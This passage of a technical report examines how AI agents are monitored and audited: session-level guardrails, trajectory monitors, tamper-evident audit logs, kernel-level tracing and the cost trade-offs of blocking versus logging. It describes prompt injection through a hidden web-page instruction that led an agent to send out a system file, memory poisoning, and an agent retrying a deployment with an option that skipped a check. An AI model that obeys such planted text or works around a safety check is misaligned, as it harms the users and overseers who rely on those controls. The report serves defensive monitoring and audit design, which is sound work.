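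Subagents have separate lists, but some of their text also appears in the parent's. The planner's call c2 contains the subagent's task, and the result of c2 contains the subagent's report. Matching these passages suggests where a subagent belongs, but it is weaker evidence than a parent ID because a harness may reword the task or give several subagents the same task. Matching can also trace a summary if the model wrote it through the same gateway, because the text appears first as a response and then at the start of the new list.

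Prefix matching cannot connect conversations that share no text, so it will not reveal that one person held twenty of them.

### Rules about sequences

While a run is in progress, a session lets a guardrail apply rules about combinations of steps. Microsoft's Slack example, in which posting becomes dangerous after the agent has read a confidential document, needs only a small amount of memory:

1. When a tool returns sensitive data, the guardrail sets a flag for that session.
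2. Before any tool sends a message outside the company, the guardrail checks the flag.
3. If the flag is set, the guardrail blocks or holds the message.

In the missing-order run, the planner reads the customer's record at c1 and the subagent sends the email at c4. Dynamo's scheme gives these steps different session IDs. A guardrail that kept a separate flag for each ID would detect no problem at c4, because the subagent itself had read only a contact address. The subagent therefore has to inherit the planner's flag when it starts, which requires a parent ID. The flag also has to pass back to the planner, since a subagent that reads sensitive data may include it in its report. If a subagent has no parent ID, the guardrail can treat the flag as set as a precaution, but this causes more false alarms.

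The rule would stop a legitimate email in this run, because a carrier needs the address to trace a parcel. The retailer could exempt emails to the carrier or limit what they may contain, but sequence rules need a similar adjustment for every workflow that both reads and sends data.

Sending an identifier does not create such a rule. CrowdStrike's endpoint keeps no context between calls, regardless of their `span_id`. NVIDIA describes Dynamo's session identity as passive metadata that affects how the software handles requests only if someone configures a separate policy to use it. Another component has to keep the flag and check it before the action.

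Runlayer sells session policies of this type for cases such as an agent switching to a different resource midway through a session. Its ability to enforce them depends on where the events come from. Hooks in a coding tool can report a call before it runs, but Claude Code's telemetry feed only allows observation, and Runlayer imports web chats from a provider only after they have happened.

Fixed rules catch only the sequences of steps that someone anticipated. A trajectory monitor is a guardrail that judges the whole sequence so far, usually with another language model. Snowflake, a data platform company, built one with two stages. A small model screens every trajectory, and a stronger model reviews the ones it flags, using added information such as the user's role and authorization.

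In a trial on about 12,000 trajectories from in-house engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One was a real case in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were doing software development that resembled mapping a network for an attack.

Snowflake also ran the system for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to test systems by attacking them. The system initially found risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts once it considered what they were authorized to do. This supports Snowflake's claim that a reconstructed run is easier to judge with information about permissions, which a session ID doesn't provide. The test doesn't establish how much harm the system misses. Three other models reviewed every trace, and people examined the traces those models disagreed on, but Snowflake doesn't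 report what this review found.

### When the harm is spread over several sessions

A session rule does not stop a person who splits a harmful task across sessions. An employee could ask a support agent for one customer record per conversation and collect 200 records without triggering a five-record session limit. The guardrail must also count records per user, which requires a user identifier that stays the same across sessions.

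OpenAI asks developers to send an identifier, called `safety_identifier`, with each request. It should stay the same for each end user, and developers should hash email addresses or internal IDs so that OpenAI receives no personal information. OpenAI can then block one person without cutting off the developer's whole organization. The field is recommended but not required, and the value does not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions, so the developer has to supply it each time.

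The scheme is weaker for anonymous users. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* allows a session ID instead for visitors who haven't logged in, so a visitor who starts a new session appears to be a new user. A blocked user could also open another account, and OpenAI leaves it to developers to prevent that.

Detecting a pattern across sessions also requires keeping the earlier sessions, which conflicts with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems OpenAI had been using under zero-retention agreements evaluate each interaction individually. It lists risks that these systems can miss, including people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop.

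OpenAI's response is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on August 19, 2026. The system works in this order:

1. The prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to hold them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together for signs of misuse.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity, without the content.
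4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records.
5. OpenAI decides whether to restrict access. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant content.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September, and its developer documentation now lists the system as an option for customers who set up their own storage. The documentation also allows OpenAI to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, with advance written notice. Under one alternative, OpenAI keeps those customers' content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no human reviews the logs unless the law requires it. Under another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

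The design lets automated checks examine more, but the announcement gives no detection rates and doesn't explain how the system decides which interactions are related. The missing explanation matters most for detecting coordination across accounts. If the accounts belong to different companies, each with its own storage, the system would need some way to compare them without moving the content. OpenAI also has to make enforcement decisions based on a category and a severity level, so correcting a false alarm may depend on whether the customer is willing to share what happened.

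Snowflake, which worked with OpenAI on the design, describes the safety reviews as offline. The system therefore probably can't stop the action that completes a pattern, although OpenAI can restrict the user afterwards. Snowflake plans to feed the signals into its own trajectory monitor, where they could help security staff decide which runs to examine first.

Some of the difficulties apply to any private monitoring system. The engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, Tetali, lists several open challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, including appeals, incidents, software updates and the question of which components each party has to trust.

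Anthropic requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Retaining the content lets a provider compare sessions itself and check suspicions against the actual messages during that time. OpenAI argues that such requirements conflict with many organizations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

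## What an audit trail must record to serve as evidence

Software can rebuild a run only from what the records contain, and many products record too little to settle a dispute. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* describes the traces from its Dynamo software as "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log". Engineers use such traces to find out why an agent was slow. An audit trail is a durable record of what an agent did, on whose authority it acted, and what the guardrail decided. People who didn't build the agent, such as a customer's lawyer or a regulator, may have to rely on it.

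If a support agent issued a refund, Dynamo's trace would show that the model called `issue_refund`, when the model's response ended and how many tokens the response contained. The trace omits the arguments by design, so it wouldn't show the amount or the order number. The harness can also report whether the tool succeeded, but only if the developer sets this up, and NVIDIA's instructions allow for some of these reports being lost.

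To turn the trace into an audit trail, a developer would have to make several changes:

- Store the messages, arguments and results. Dynamo can write message contents to a separate audit file that shares a request ID with the trace.
- Add the user, any approval and the guardrail's verdict.
- Write a record before each action, and stop the action if the write fails.
- Move the files out of the temporary directory where Dynamo puts them by default, and protect them from changes.

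NVIDIA's audit file covers the first change. It uses the same file-writing mechanism as the trace, and NVIDIA mentions no signature or other protection for it. The third change makes the agent less reliable, because the agent has to stop whenever the log storage fails. A profiler can keep running, since losing a few measurements does little harm.

### The fields a reviewer needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. A reviewer has to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

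The table lists the fields that a reviewer needs, with invented entries for a refund on order #58291.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Who asked, which agent acted, and what allowed it to? | Customer 7712; support agent; may refund up to $500 |
| Task | What was the agent supposed to do? | Refund an order that never arrived |
| Full tool arguments | What exactly did the agent try to do? | `issue_refund`, order 58291, $480 |
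| Result | Did the action happen? | Payment system confirmed $480 |
| Time | Did the approval come before the action? | Proposed 10:02, approved 10:09, paid 10:10 |
| Approval | Who agreed, and to what? | Employee 31, for this call only |
| Policy version | Which rules applied at the time? | Refund policy 12 |
| Verdict and reason | What did the guardrail decide, and why? | Hold: amount above $200 |

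A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when a reviewer tests a rule against a log: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Suppose refunds above $200 require approval. If no relevant record has an approval field, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether a $480 refund complied, however many other events it contains. Developers should therefore work out which fields each rule needs. This works for rules that a program can check, but Nian and colleagues leave open how to handle a rule such as "don't disclose information that could identify the customer".

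The log also has to include failed attempts. Suppose a guardrail blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and an employee approves the second version. If the log holds only the sent email, a reviewer can't tell that the first version was blocked, or judge whether the agent fixed the problem or only reworded the email to get past the check.

Recording an approval once may not be enough either. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent can use the same approval several times when it retries a step or resumes after a crash. Their record format therefore counts how often the harness has used each approval, and stores the count outside the message list because the harness may shorten or roll back that list.

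Identity is harder to record when one agent delegates to another. Aegis, a guardrail that some of the same researchers built, records the session and the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of delegation that led to the call. If a planner asked a subagent to issue the refund, the reviewer would also need the parent ID that links the two.

### Recording what reached the model

Nian and colleagues concentrate on actions that a policy covers, along with the approvals and handoffs around them. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the cause of a failure often lies earlier, when the harness moves information from one place to another. They want a record each time the harness does any of the following:

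- brings a tool result into the message list
- loads rule files, tool definitions or saved memories
- shortens the history
- writes to long-term memory
- merges memories
- carries out an action
- rolls back to an earlier state
- delegates to a subagent

Each record includes where the content came from, the trust level the harness assigned to it, and what the harness turned it into. In one example, an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page is so long that the harness shortens the conversation history, which removes a restriction the user had set. The agent then saves part of the page to memory, and in a later session it retrieves that memory and takes a prohibited action. A log of tool calls would show the prohibited action but not its cause. With linked records, a reviewer can trace the action back to the web page and see where the restriction was lost.

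Shah and Kathrotia tested their format on 240 runs and inserted a fault into half of them. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults and the full records revealed 98.3%, both without false alarms. Traces modeled on OpenTelemetry's conventions revealed 23.3% of the faults and produced false alarms on 35% of the normal runs, because they lacked durable records of approvals. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that link content to its source, the share of faulty runs they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

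The test favors the full format, because the researchers inserted faults into the same transfers that their format records. The format therefore might not explain 98% of real incidents. The test still shows that a log can't reveal a fault in a step it leaves out.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues also want records to label each link between two steps as instrumented, inferred or declared, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake the agent's explanation for an observation. An instrumented link is one the harness logs directly, such as a tool producing a result. A claim that the result caused a later email is usually inferred, and someone could test it by replaying the run without that result. A declared link comes from the agent's own explanation of why it sent the email, which is weaker evidence still because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

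The three papers also treat protection against changes differently. Nian and colleagues consider it the foundation of an audit, because no other field is useful if someone may have edited it. Shah and Kathrotia build it into every record but assume that the harness and its operator are honest. Wang and colleagues treat it as separate from whether the record is correct. They found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. They consider an ordinary log adequate for debugging, where the same people write and read it, but not for an audit by someone else.

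For an agent that answers order questions and keeps no long-term memory, the fields in the table are a reasonable start. The extra records that Shah and Kathrotia propose become more valuable once the harness saves memories or shortens long histories, because the cause of an action may then be missing from the messages before it.

### Hash chains and signatures

To reveal changes to a log, developers can link its records by their hashes. Changing one character of a record produces a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one. The procedure is as follows:

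1. The harness writes a record that includes the hash of the previous record.
2. It computes the hash of the new record.
3. It sends this hash to a separate service, which signs it with a secret key that neither the agent nor the harness can read.
4. A reviewer later recomputes every hash, compares it with the one in the next record, and checks the signatures using a public key.

Here are three records of the refund, with invented fingerprints. Real ones are much longer.

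| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes a $480 refund; guardrail holds it | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee 31 approves the refund | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Payment system confirms $480 | b93a | 40d5 |

Suppose employee 31 wants to avoid blame and edits record 2 to name employee 13. The edited record's hash is e207, but record 3 still contains the original hash, b93a, so the reviewer knows that someone changed record 2.

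Employee 31 could also replace b93a with e207 in record 3. This changes the hash of record 3 to 5f68, but no later record contains its old hash, so all three records are now consistent. Without signatures, the reviewer would find nothing wrong. But the signing service signed b93a and 40d5, and the employee can't produce valid signatures for e207 and 5f68 without the key.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A hash chain without signatures doesn't stop someone from altering an entry if they can also rewrite the rest of the log.

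Signatures alone don't reveal that records have been deleted from the end of a log. If employee 31 deletes records 2 and 3, record 1 still has a valid signature, and the refund appears to be waiting for approval. To detect the deletion, the signing service has to keep the latest hash or send it to an outside party. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can publish fingerprints on a public ledger. This also limits an operator who controls the signing key and could otherwise sign a whole new history.

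These methods can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. They also preserve any false entry the harness writes, such as "$48" when the agent paid $480. Wang and colleagues similarly note that inferred links can be wrong even in a signed trace.

Developers can make some omissions visible by having the harness write one record before an action and another after it. A refund with a start record but no finish record then shows a gap. Nian and colleagues suggest similar markers for each phase of a run, because a log may otherwise look the same whether a phase never happened or nobody recorded it. They consider this an unsolved measurement problem.

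If the logs are lost, the text that the agents wrote may still hold some information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so that a reviewer with the key can later work out which agent wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. A developer has to set it up before the run, and it can't show whether an action complied with policy.

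### Checking the harness against the operating system

To catch a false or missing entry, a reviewer needs a second record from a different source. The payment system's ledger is enough for a refund, and the operating system can record the commands an agent runs on a computer.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor that uses eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the encryption library, where they are still in plain text. It also records the processes that the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. It then links a model response to the system events that followed, using these clues:

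- The process that acted descends from the agent's own process.
- The event occurred shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a system file to an outside server. The harness's log of such a run might show only a successful command. AgentSight recorded the file access and the connection to the server and reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged the run as an attack. This was a single case study, so it doesn't provide a miss rate or a false positive rate.

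AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, in three runs of each. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured its overhead at 1.7% to 4.5% and note that it loses track of effects that occur much later or in unrelated processes. Timing and matching text are circumstantial evidence of cause, and Wang and colleagues would class such links as inferred, although Zheng and colleagues say that these clues establish cause definitively.

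The operating system's record also misses some details. A refund through a payment company's interface appears as a network connection, and the amount is hidden unless the monitor can also read the encrypted traffic. If a tool runs on the model provider's servers, the local kernel has no record of its work. The harness can record which employee approved a refund and which policy applied. A reviewer therefore needs both records, and a mismatch between them is a reason to investigate.

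Sysdig, a company that sells kernel-level monitoring, claims that about seven processes are visible at the kernel level for every action an agent writes in its log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, a report on the company's product launch, gives the figure without a sample size or method. One build command can start dozens of processes that are all part of the same logged action, so the figure, even if accurate, doesn't mean that agents hide six actions out of seven. It does suggest how much detail a harness log leaves out.

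### Storage, secrets and retention

The records are small, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's tests, because they hold identifiers, labels and hashes and point to the full text stored elsewhere. A retailer whose agent handles 10,000 runs a day, with 20 records each, would produce about 105 megabytes a day, or 38 gigabytes a year. Creating a record, including its hash, typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. A request to an outside signing service would add to that time.

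The full text takes more space, and screenshots from agents that operate a computer through its screen take even more. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand full screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, and a company can't capture them again later because the screen will have changed.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. In the order-status example, the flagged call contained a customer's bank and social security numbers, so an audit trail that stores the call's full arguments also stores those numbers. Over time, such a log may contain more secrets than any single database the agent can read.

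Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store, separate from the chained records. Where a record needs an identifier, it can hold a keyed hash of that identifier, which requires a secret key to compute. An ordinary hash would give weak protection to a social security number, because a computer can hash every possible nine-digit number and look for a match.

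This separation also lets the company delete an email without breaking the chain, if the chain holds only the email's hash. A reviewer could then no longer read the company's copy, but could still use the hash to confirm that a copy from the recipient is genuine. Wang and colleagues note that removing private material may remove what a reviewer needs to check. They suggest signing the structure of a run, meaning its steps, links and order, which would reveal deletions and reordering without disclosing the contents.

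Shah and Kathrotia say that a company has to keep the conversation behind an agent's saved memory for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise a reviewer can't trace where the memory came from. If the agent remembers customers for years, this conflicts with a policy of deleting conversations after 30 days. The company could delete the memory along with the conversation, but the agent would be less useful.

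Access to the audit trail also needs limits. Most reviewers can start with the verdicts and the order of events, and request the full text only for the runs they investigate. If a company uses a language model to review its logs, the stored text may include prompt injections the agent encountered, which can mislead the reviewing model too.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation by the organizations that use it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

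Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that Annex III of the Act covers. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under these rules, while one that only answers questions about orders normally would not. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, is a second high-risk group.

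The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in products under the safety laws in Annex I, section A | August 2, 2028 |

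The date for stand-alone systems had been August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas says the amendment also clarifies a grace period in Article 111, which concerns systems already on the market.

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, govern how long companies must keep the logs. Article 19 covers providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 covers deployers, which use it in their work. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer whose only logs were the responses that OpenAI stores for 30 days by default would not meet the six-month minimum.

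Article 12 mostly states what logs are for and lets the provider choose the fields. It doesn't mention hash chains or signatures, so a log could meet its wording and still be easy to alter. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical fields, such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls, are insufficient when people and AI systems share high-risk work. The paper contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. No court has to accept its argument about what the law requires, but it does identify a weakness in the refund log above, where "Employee 31 approved" doesn't show what information the employee had on screen or whether they read it.

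## Blocking, holding and logging: what the cost arithmetic shows

An audit trail can show that an agent paid a refund it shouldn't have, but it can't return the money. A guardrail can prevent the payment only if its verdict takes effect before the action, and then each false alarm interrupts someone's legitimate work. Developers weigh harmful actions against interrupted work when they set a guardrail to block, hold or only log.

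### What each mode does to a run

In Check Point's service, developers choose a mode for each project, which is usually one application or part of one. In "enforce" mode, the top-level flag in the response is true when any detector triggers, and the harness can then refuse the call. In "detect" mode, the flag is always false, but detections still appear on the dashboard. According to Lakera's documentation, they also appear in the response's breakdown if the harness requests one.

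According to Lakera's *Projects*, the detectors give the same results in both settings, so a team can switch between them without changing code. A request without a project ID always gets enforcement, under a default policy that runs every defense. A developer who forgets the ID could block customers while believing that the service is only logging.

When the harness refuses a call, it can report the refusal to the model or end the run. The wrapper in Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* tells the model why the call was refused, whether a retry may succeed and how long to wait. In the JavaScript version, OpenAI's software marks that refusal as the output of a "completed" call, so a reviewer who counted refunds by status alone would include refused ones. OpenAI's own guardrails library also rejects the call and lets the agent continue by default, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, but developers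 can set it to halt the run.

Runlayer has a setting between these two. Once any scanner blocks a call, Runlayer denies every later tool call in the session. The agent keeps running but can't use tools to find another way to do what the guardrail refused. If the block was a false positive, the user still loses the rest of the task. In monitor-only sessions, Runlayer records alerts and never blocks calls.

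Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits the number of denials instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each denial goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to get around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

A system that holds actions for review needs a rule for when no reviewer responds. For agents that do security testing, OpenAI advises refusing the action if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable.

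### When the guardrail fails or runs late

When a guardrail returns no verdict, for example because the screening service is down, a system that fails closed refuses the action, so an outage has the same effect as a burst of false positives. A system that fails open lets the action proceed, so an outage has the same effect as a burst of misses.

Defaults for what happens when a check can't run vary, sometimes within one product. Arcjet's tool wrapper fails closed, but the function underneath it, which developers call directly to screen a user's message, fails open and returns "allow". The developer has to check separately whether the rules ran. OpenAI's library continues by default and reports that the check found no violation. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it means failing open. In a log that stores only the verdict, these outages would look like clean results.

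Log-only mode may still interrupt agents if the screening service goes down. In agentgateway (as described in *About guardrails*) and the Apache APISIX plugin, the log-only setting applies to verdicts but not to errors, so both gateways reject traffic by default when they can't reach the service. A company could therefore cut off its agents during a trial that was meant to affect nobody.

Logging doesn't necessarily save time either. A guard in agentgateway's log-only mode still calls its provider, so it adds the same delay and cost as one that blocks. The project estimates that pattern matching takes less than a millisecond and an outside moderation service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) reports that a more thorough check takes a median of 430 milliseconds and costs $0.0028 per action, and that 5% of checks take longer than 1.9 seconds. At the median speed, 50 such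 checks would add about 21 seconds and 14 cents to a run. The paper suggests making the agent wait only for actions with effects outside the company, and checking lower-risk internal actions in the background.

OpenAI recommends running input checks in parallel with the model when speed matters more than wasted work, and before the model when starting the agent is costly or risky. A compromise is to let the model start writing immediately but have the harness wait for the check's result before executing the first tool call.

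### A rule for choosing between blocking and logging

The following rule is this report's own simplification. It ignores review costs and assumes that a block always works. For an action that a guardrail has flagged, let:

- *q* be the probability that the action is harmful
- *L* be the loss if it is harmful and goes ahead
- *r* be the share of that loss that later review can recover
- *C* be the cost of stopping a legitimate action

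Logging lets the action proceed, so its expected cost is *q*(1 − *r*)*L*. Blocking costs money only when the action was legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*C*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*q*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose *q* is 1%, *L* is $10,000 and *C* is $20.

| Flagged action | Recoverable share (*r*) | Expected cost of logging | Expected cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
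|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, such as emailing customer records to a stranger | 0 | $100 | $19.80 | Block |
| Largely recoverable, such as a payment the bank can reverse | 0.9 | $10 | $19.80 | Log |

The choice changes when the recoverable share is about 80%. Under the same rule, preventing one harmful action is worth up to (1 − *r*)*L*/*C* false alarms, which is 500 for the irreversible action in the table and 50 for the recoverable one. *RESCUE* (2026) derives a similar break-even point for monitors that stop robots, comparing the cost saved by stopping failures early with the extra cost of a false alarm, including the reset and retry.

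The recoverable share depends on how quickly someone reads the log. If a review within an hour recovers 90% of a payment but a review after a week recovers only half, waiting a week raises the cost of logging from $10 to $50, and blocking becomes the cheaper option.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the harness does after the refusal. A cost of $20 might be reasonable for an abandoned task, but if the agent receives the denial as a message and finds another way for 50 cents, blocking is cheaper for both actions in the table. With Runlayer's session-wide denial, *C* includes all the work the agent can no longer do.

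Holding the action takes a reviewer's time but can avoid both losses. Suppose a review costs $5 and the reviewer always approves legitimate actions. If they also catch every harmful one, holding the irreversible action costs $5, compared with $19.80 for blocking it. If they catch only 80%, the expected cost of holding rises to $25, and blocking costs less. Holding is cheaper here only if the reviewer catches more than about 85% of harmful actions.

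*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed rule of the same kind. The system multiplies the probability that a tool call is wrong by the severity of the consequences. It then picks the lowest-cost response from a set that depends on whether the action is reversible. For example, it can try a reversible change in a sandbox or ask a person to approve a serious irreversible one.

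They compared this rule with others in a simulation, giving each the same computing budget. When a gate ranked actions only by the probability of error, 14.75% of runs had a seriously harmful failure. Their rule reduced this to 7.02%. A simpler gate that ranked actions by probability times consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. When they removed the responses tailored to reversibility and left only automated verification, the failure rate rose to 15.53%.

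These results depend on the researchers' numerical assumptions, including that human approval removes 96% of failures. The simulation supports considering consequences and reversibility, but it can't show how much harm a real deployment would avoid.

A rule that judges actions one at a time can also permit too much risk in total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes keeping a running total of the irreversible risk taken by all agents acting for one person or organization. In its tests, gates that judged each action separately approved every action, and the total risk exceeded the limit by up to 48 times. Zhang and colleagues also tested a risk budget, but applied it to single runs, where it raised the rate of harmful runs to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Once a run had used up its budget, the system used its checks on low-risk actions. A budget therefore looks more useful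 for capping irreversible actions across a group of agents than for distributing checks within a run.

### How false alarms accumulate

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of calls in a run, so even a low false positive rate per call can affect many long runs. If each legitimate call triggers a false alarm with probability *f*, and the calls are independent, the share of legitimate runs with at least one false alarm in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table uses 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for its coding agent, and 1.2%, to show the effect of tripling it.

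| Calls in the run | Runs interrupted at 0.4% | Runs interrupted at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 11% |
| 50 | 18% | 45% |
| 200 | 55% | 91% |

To interrupt fewer than 5% of 50-call runs, a guardrail would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

Real calls aren't independent. If a guardrail often wrongly blocks calls to a particular tool, its false alarms will cluster in the runs that use that tool. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the average stays at 0.2 false alarms per 50-call run, but fewer runs have one. With complete clustering, 0.4% of runs would have every call blocked and the rest would have no false alarms. If no run had more than one false alarm, 20% of runs would be interrupted, so the 18% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case for the average user. However, someone whose daily work needs a tool that the guardrail often blocks could be interrupted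 every time.

Agents create some of this clustering themselves by repeating a refused call. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that checks each call against formal rules. When the guardrail gave no reason for refusing, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When it gave a reason, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a blocked call, or try others that are also blocked, until they use up their allowance without finishing the task.

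Repetition also affects limits such as Anthropic's limit of three denials in a row. If false alarms were independent, three given calls would all be wrongly denied about once in 16 million times, so the limit would almost never stop a legitimate run. But if the agent keeps retrying the same harmless call, a single mistake by the guardrail can produce all three denials.

One company's experience suggests that false alarms do add up over a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of coding sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included a denial since mid-May. Independent false alarms on 0.4% of checked calls would produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked calls. But this doesn't test the formula, because Anthropic doesn't give session lengths and some of the denials were presumably correct.

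### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. The guardrail catches 83% of harmful calls, again Anthropic's figure, and flags 0.4% of legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Legitimate calls | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

Only 83 of about 4,083 alarms (2%) are real because harmful calls are so rare, which is known as the base-rate effect. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) used a test set in which 8.1% of runs went wrong, a share chosen to be conservative. At that rate, about 95% of the same guardrail's alarms would be real. A company therefore can't assume that a vendor's alarms will be as reliable in its own traffic as they were in a benchmark.

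Blocking can still be worthwhile when 98% of alarms are false, which is about 48 false alarms for each real one. For the irreversible action above, blocking is worthwhile up to 500 false alarms per real one. With the same costs, it would prevent $830,000 in losses and cost about $80,000 in interrupted work. For the recoverable action, the limit is only 50, so blocking and logging cost almost the same.

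The 2% figure compares totals, so it holds whether or not the guardrail's misses are independent. Dependence does change how many harmful runs go completely unflagged. If ten runs contain ten harmful calls each and the misses are independent, the guardrail will almost certainly flag each run at least once. But if an attacker has found wording that reliably gets past the guardrail, all ten calls in a run may pass.

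### What blocking does to the agent's task

Blocking is most valuable when an action can't be undone, such as sending an email that discloses customer data. How much it reduces the agent's performance depends on how much legitimate work the policy allows. Sankar and colleagues measured this with five Qwen models on simulated customer service tasks. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 68.9% when it refused calls without giving a reason, and 70.9% when it explained its refusals. The difference between no guardrail and explained refusals could be due to chance.

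The loss of legitimate work was much larger in a second test, where the guardrail let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the test, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with almost no loss of legitimate work. A strict policy can therefore have little effect on the legitimate work of an agent that only looks things up.

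*AgentVisor* (2026) argues that a strict refusal often makes the task fail even when a safe alternative exists. Its system tells the agent which rule the call broke and what would be acceptable. The agent then revises the call once and, as the paper describes it, executes it immediately. A second check before execution would be safer, because an agent influenced by an attacker could use the explanation to find a version that passes. MENTOR's guardrail suggests an exact call that the rules allow, which makes this harder.

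An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying to get around it. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic's classifier is designed to block the second attempt. A guardrail that recognized only the first form of the command would have missed the retry.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to remove the protection. *Parallax* (2026) warns that users will disable a safety layer they find disruptive, as happened with overly aggressive antivirus software. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens with agents, and the rule above doesn't account for it. If a false alarm makes someone switch off the guardrail, the damage includes every harmful action the guardrail would have stopped later.

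### What logging depends on

Logging lets legitimate work continue and gives reviewers time to look for patterns across many runs, such as an employee who requests one customer record per conversation. A system that blocks actions can also keep these logs. Nian and colleagues point out that the component that intercepts an action can record it and the verdict, whether or not it allows the action.

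If the guardrail only logs, however, someone has to read the alarms before the loss becomes permanent. At two minutes each, the 4,083 alarms in the example would take about 136 hours to review. Sorting them by the guardrail's own scores may not help reviewers find the true alarms first. In tests of mainstream safety monitors, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms concerned safe runs, and that false and true alarms often received similar scores. Sorting by the size of the possible loss and the time left to reverse it would be more useful.

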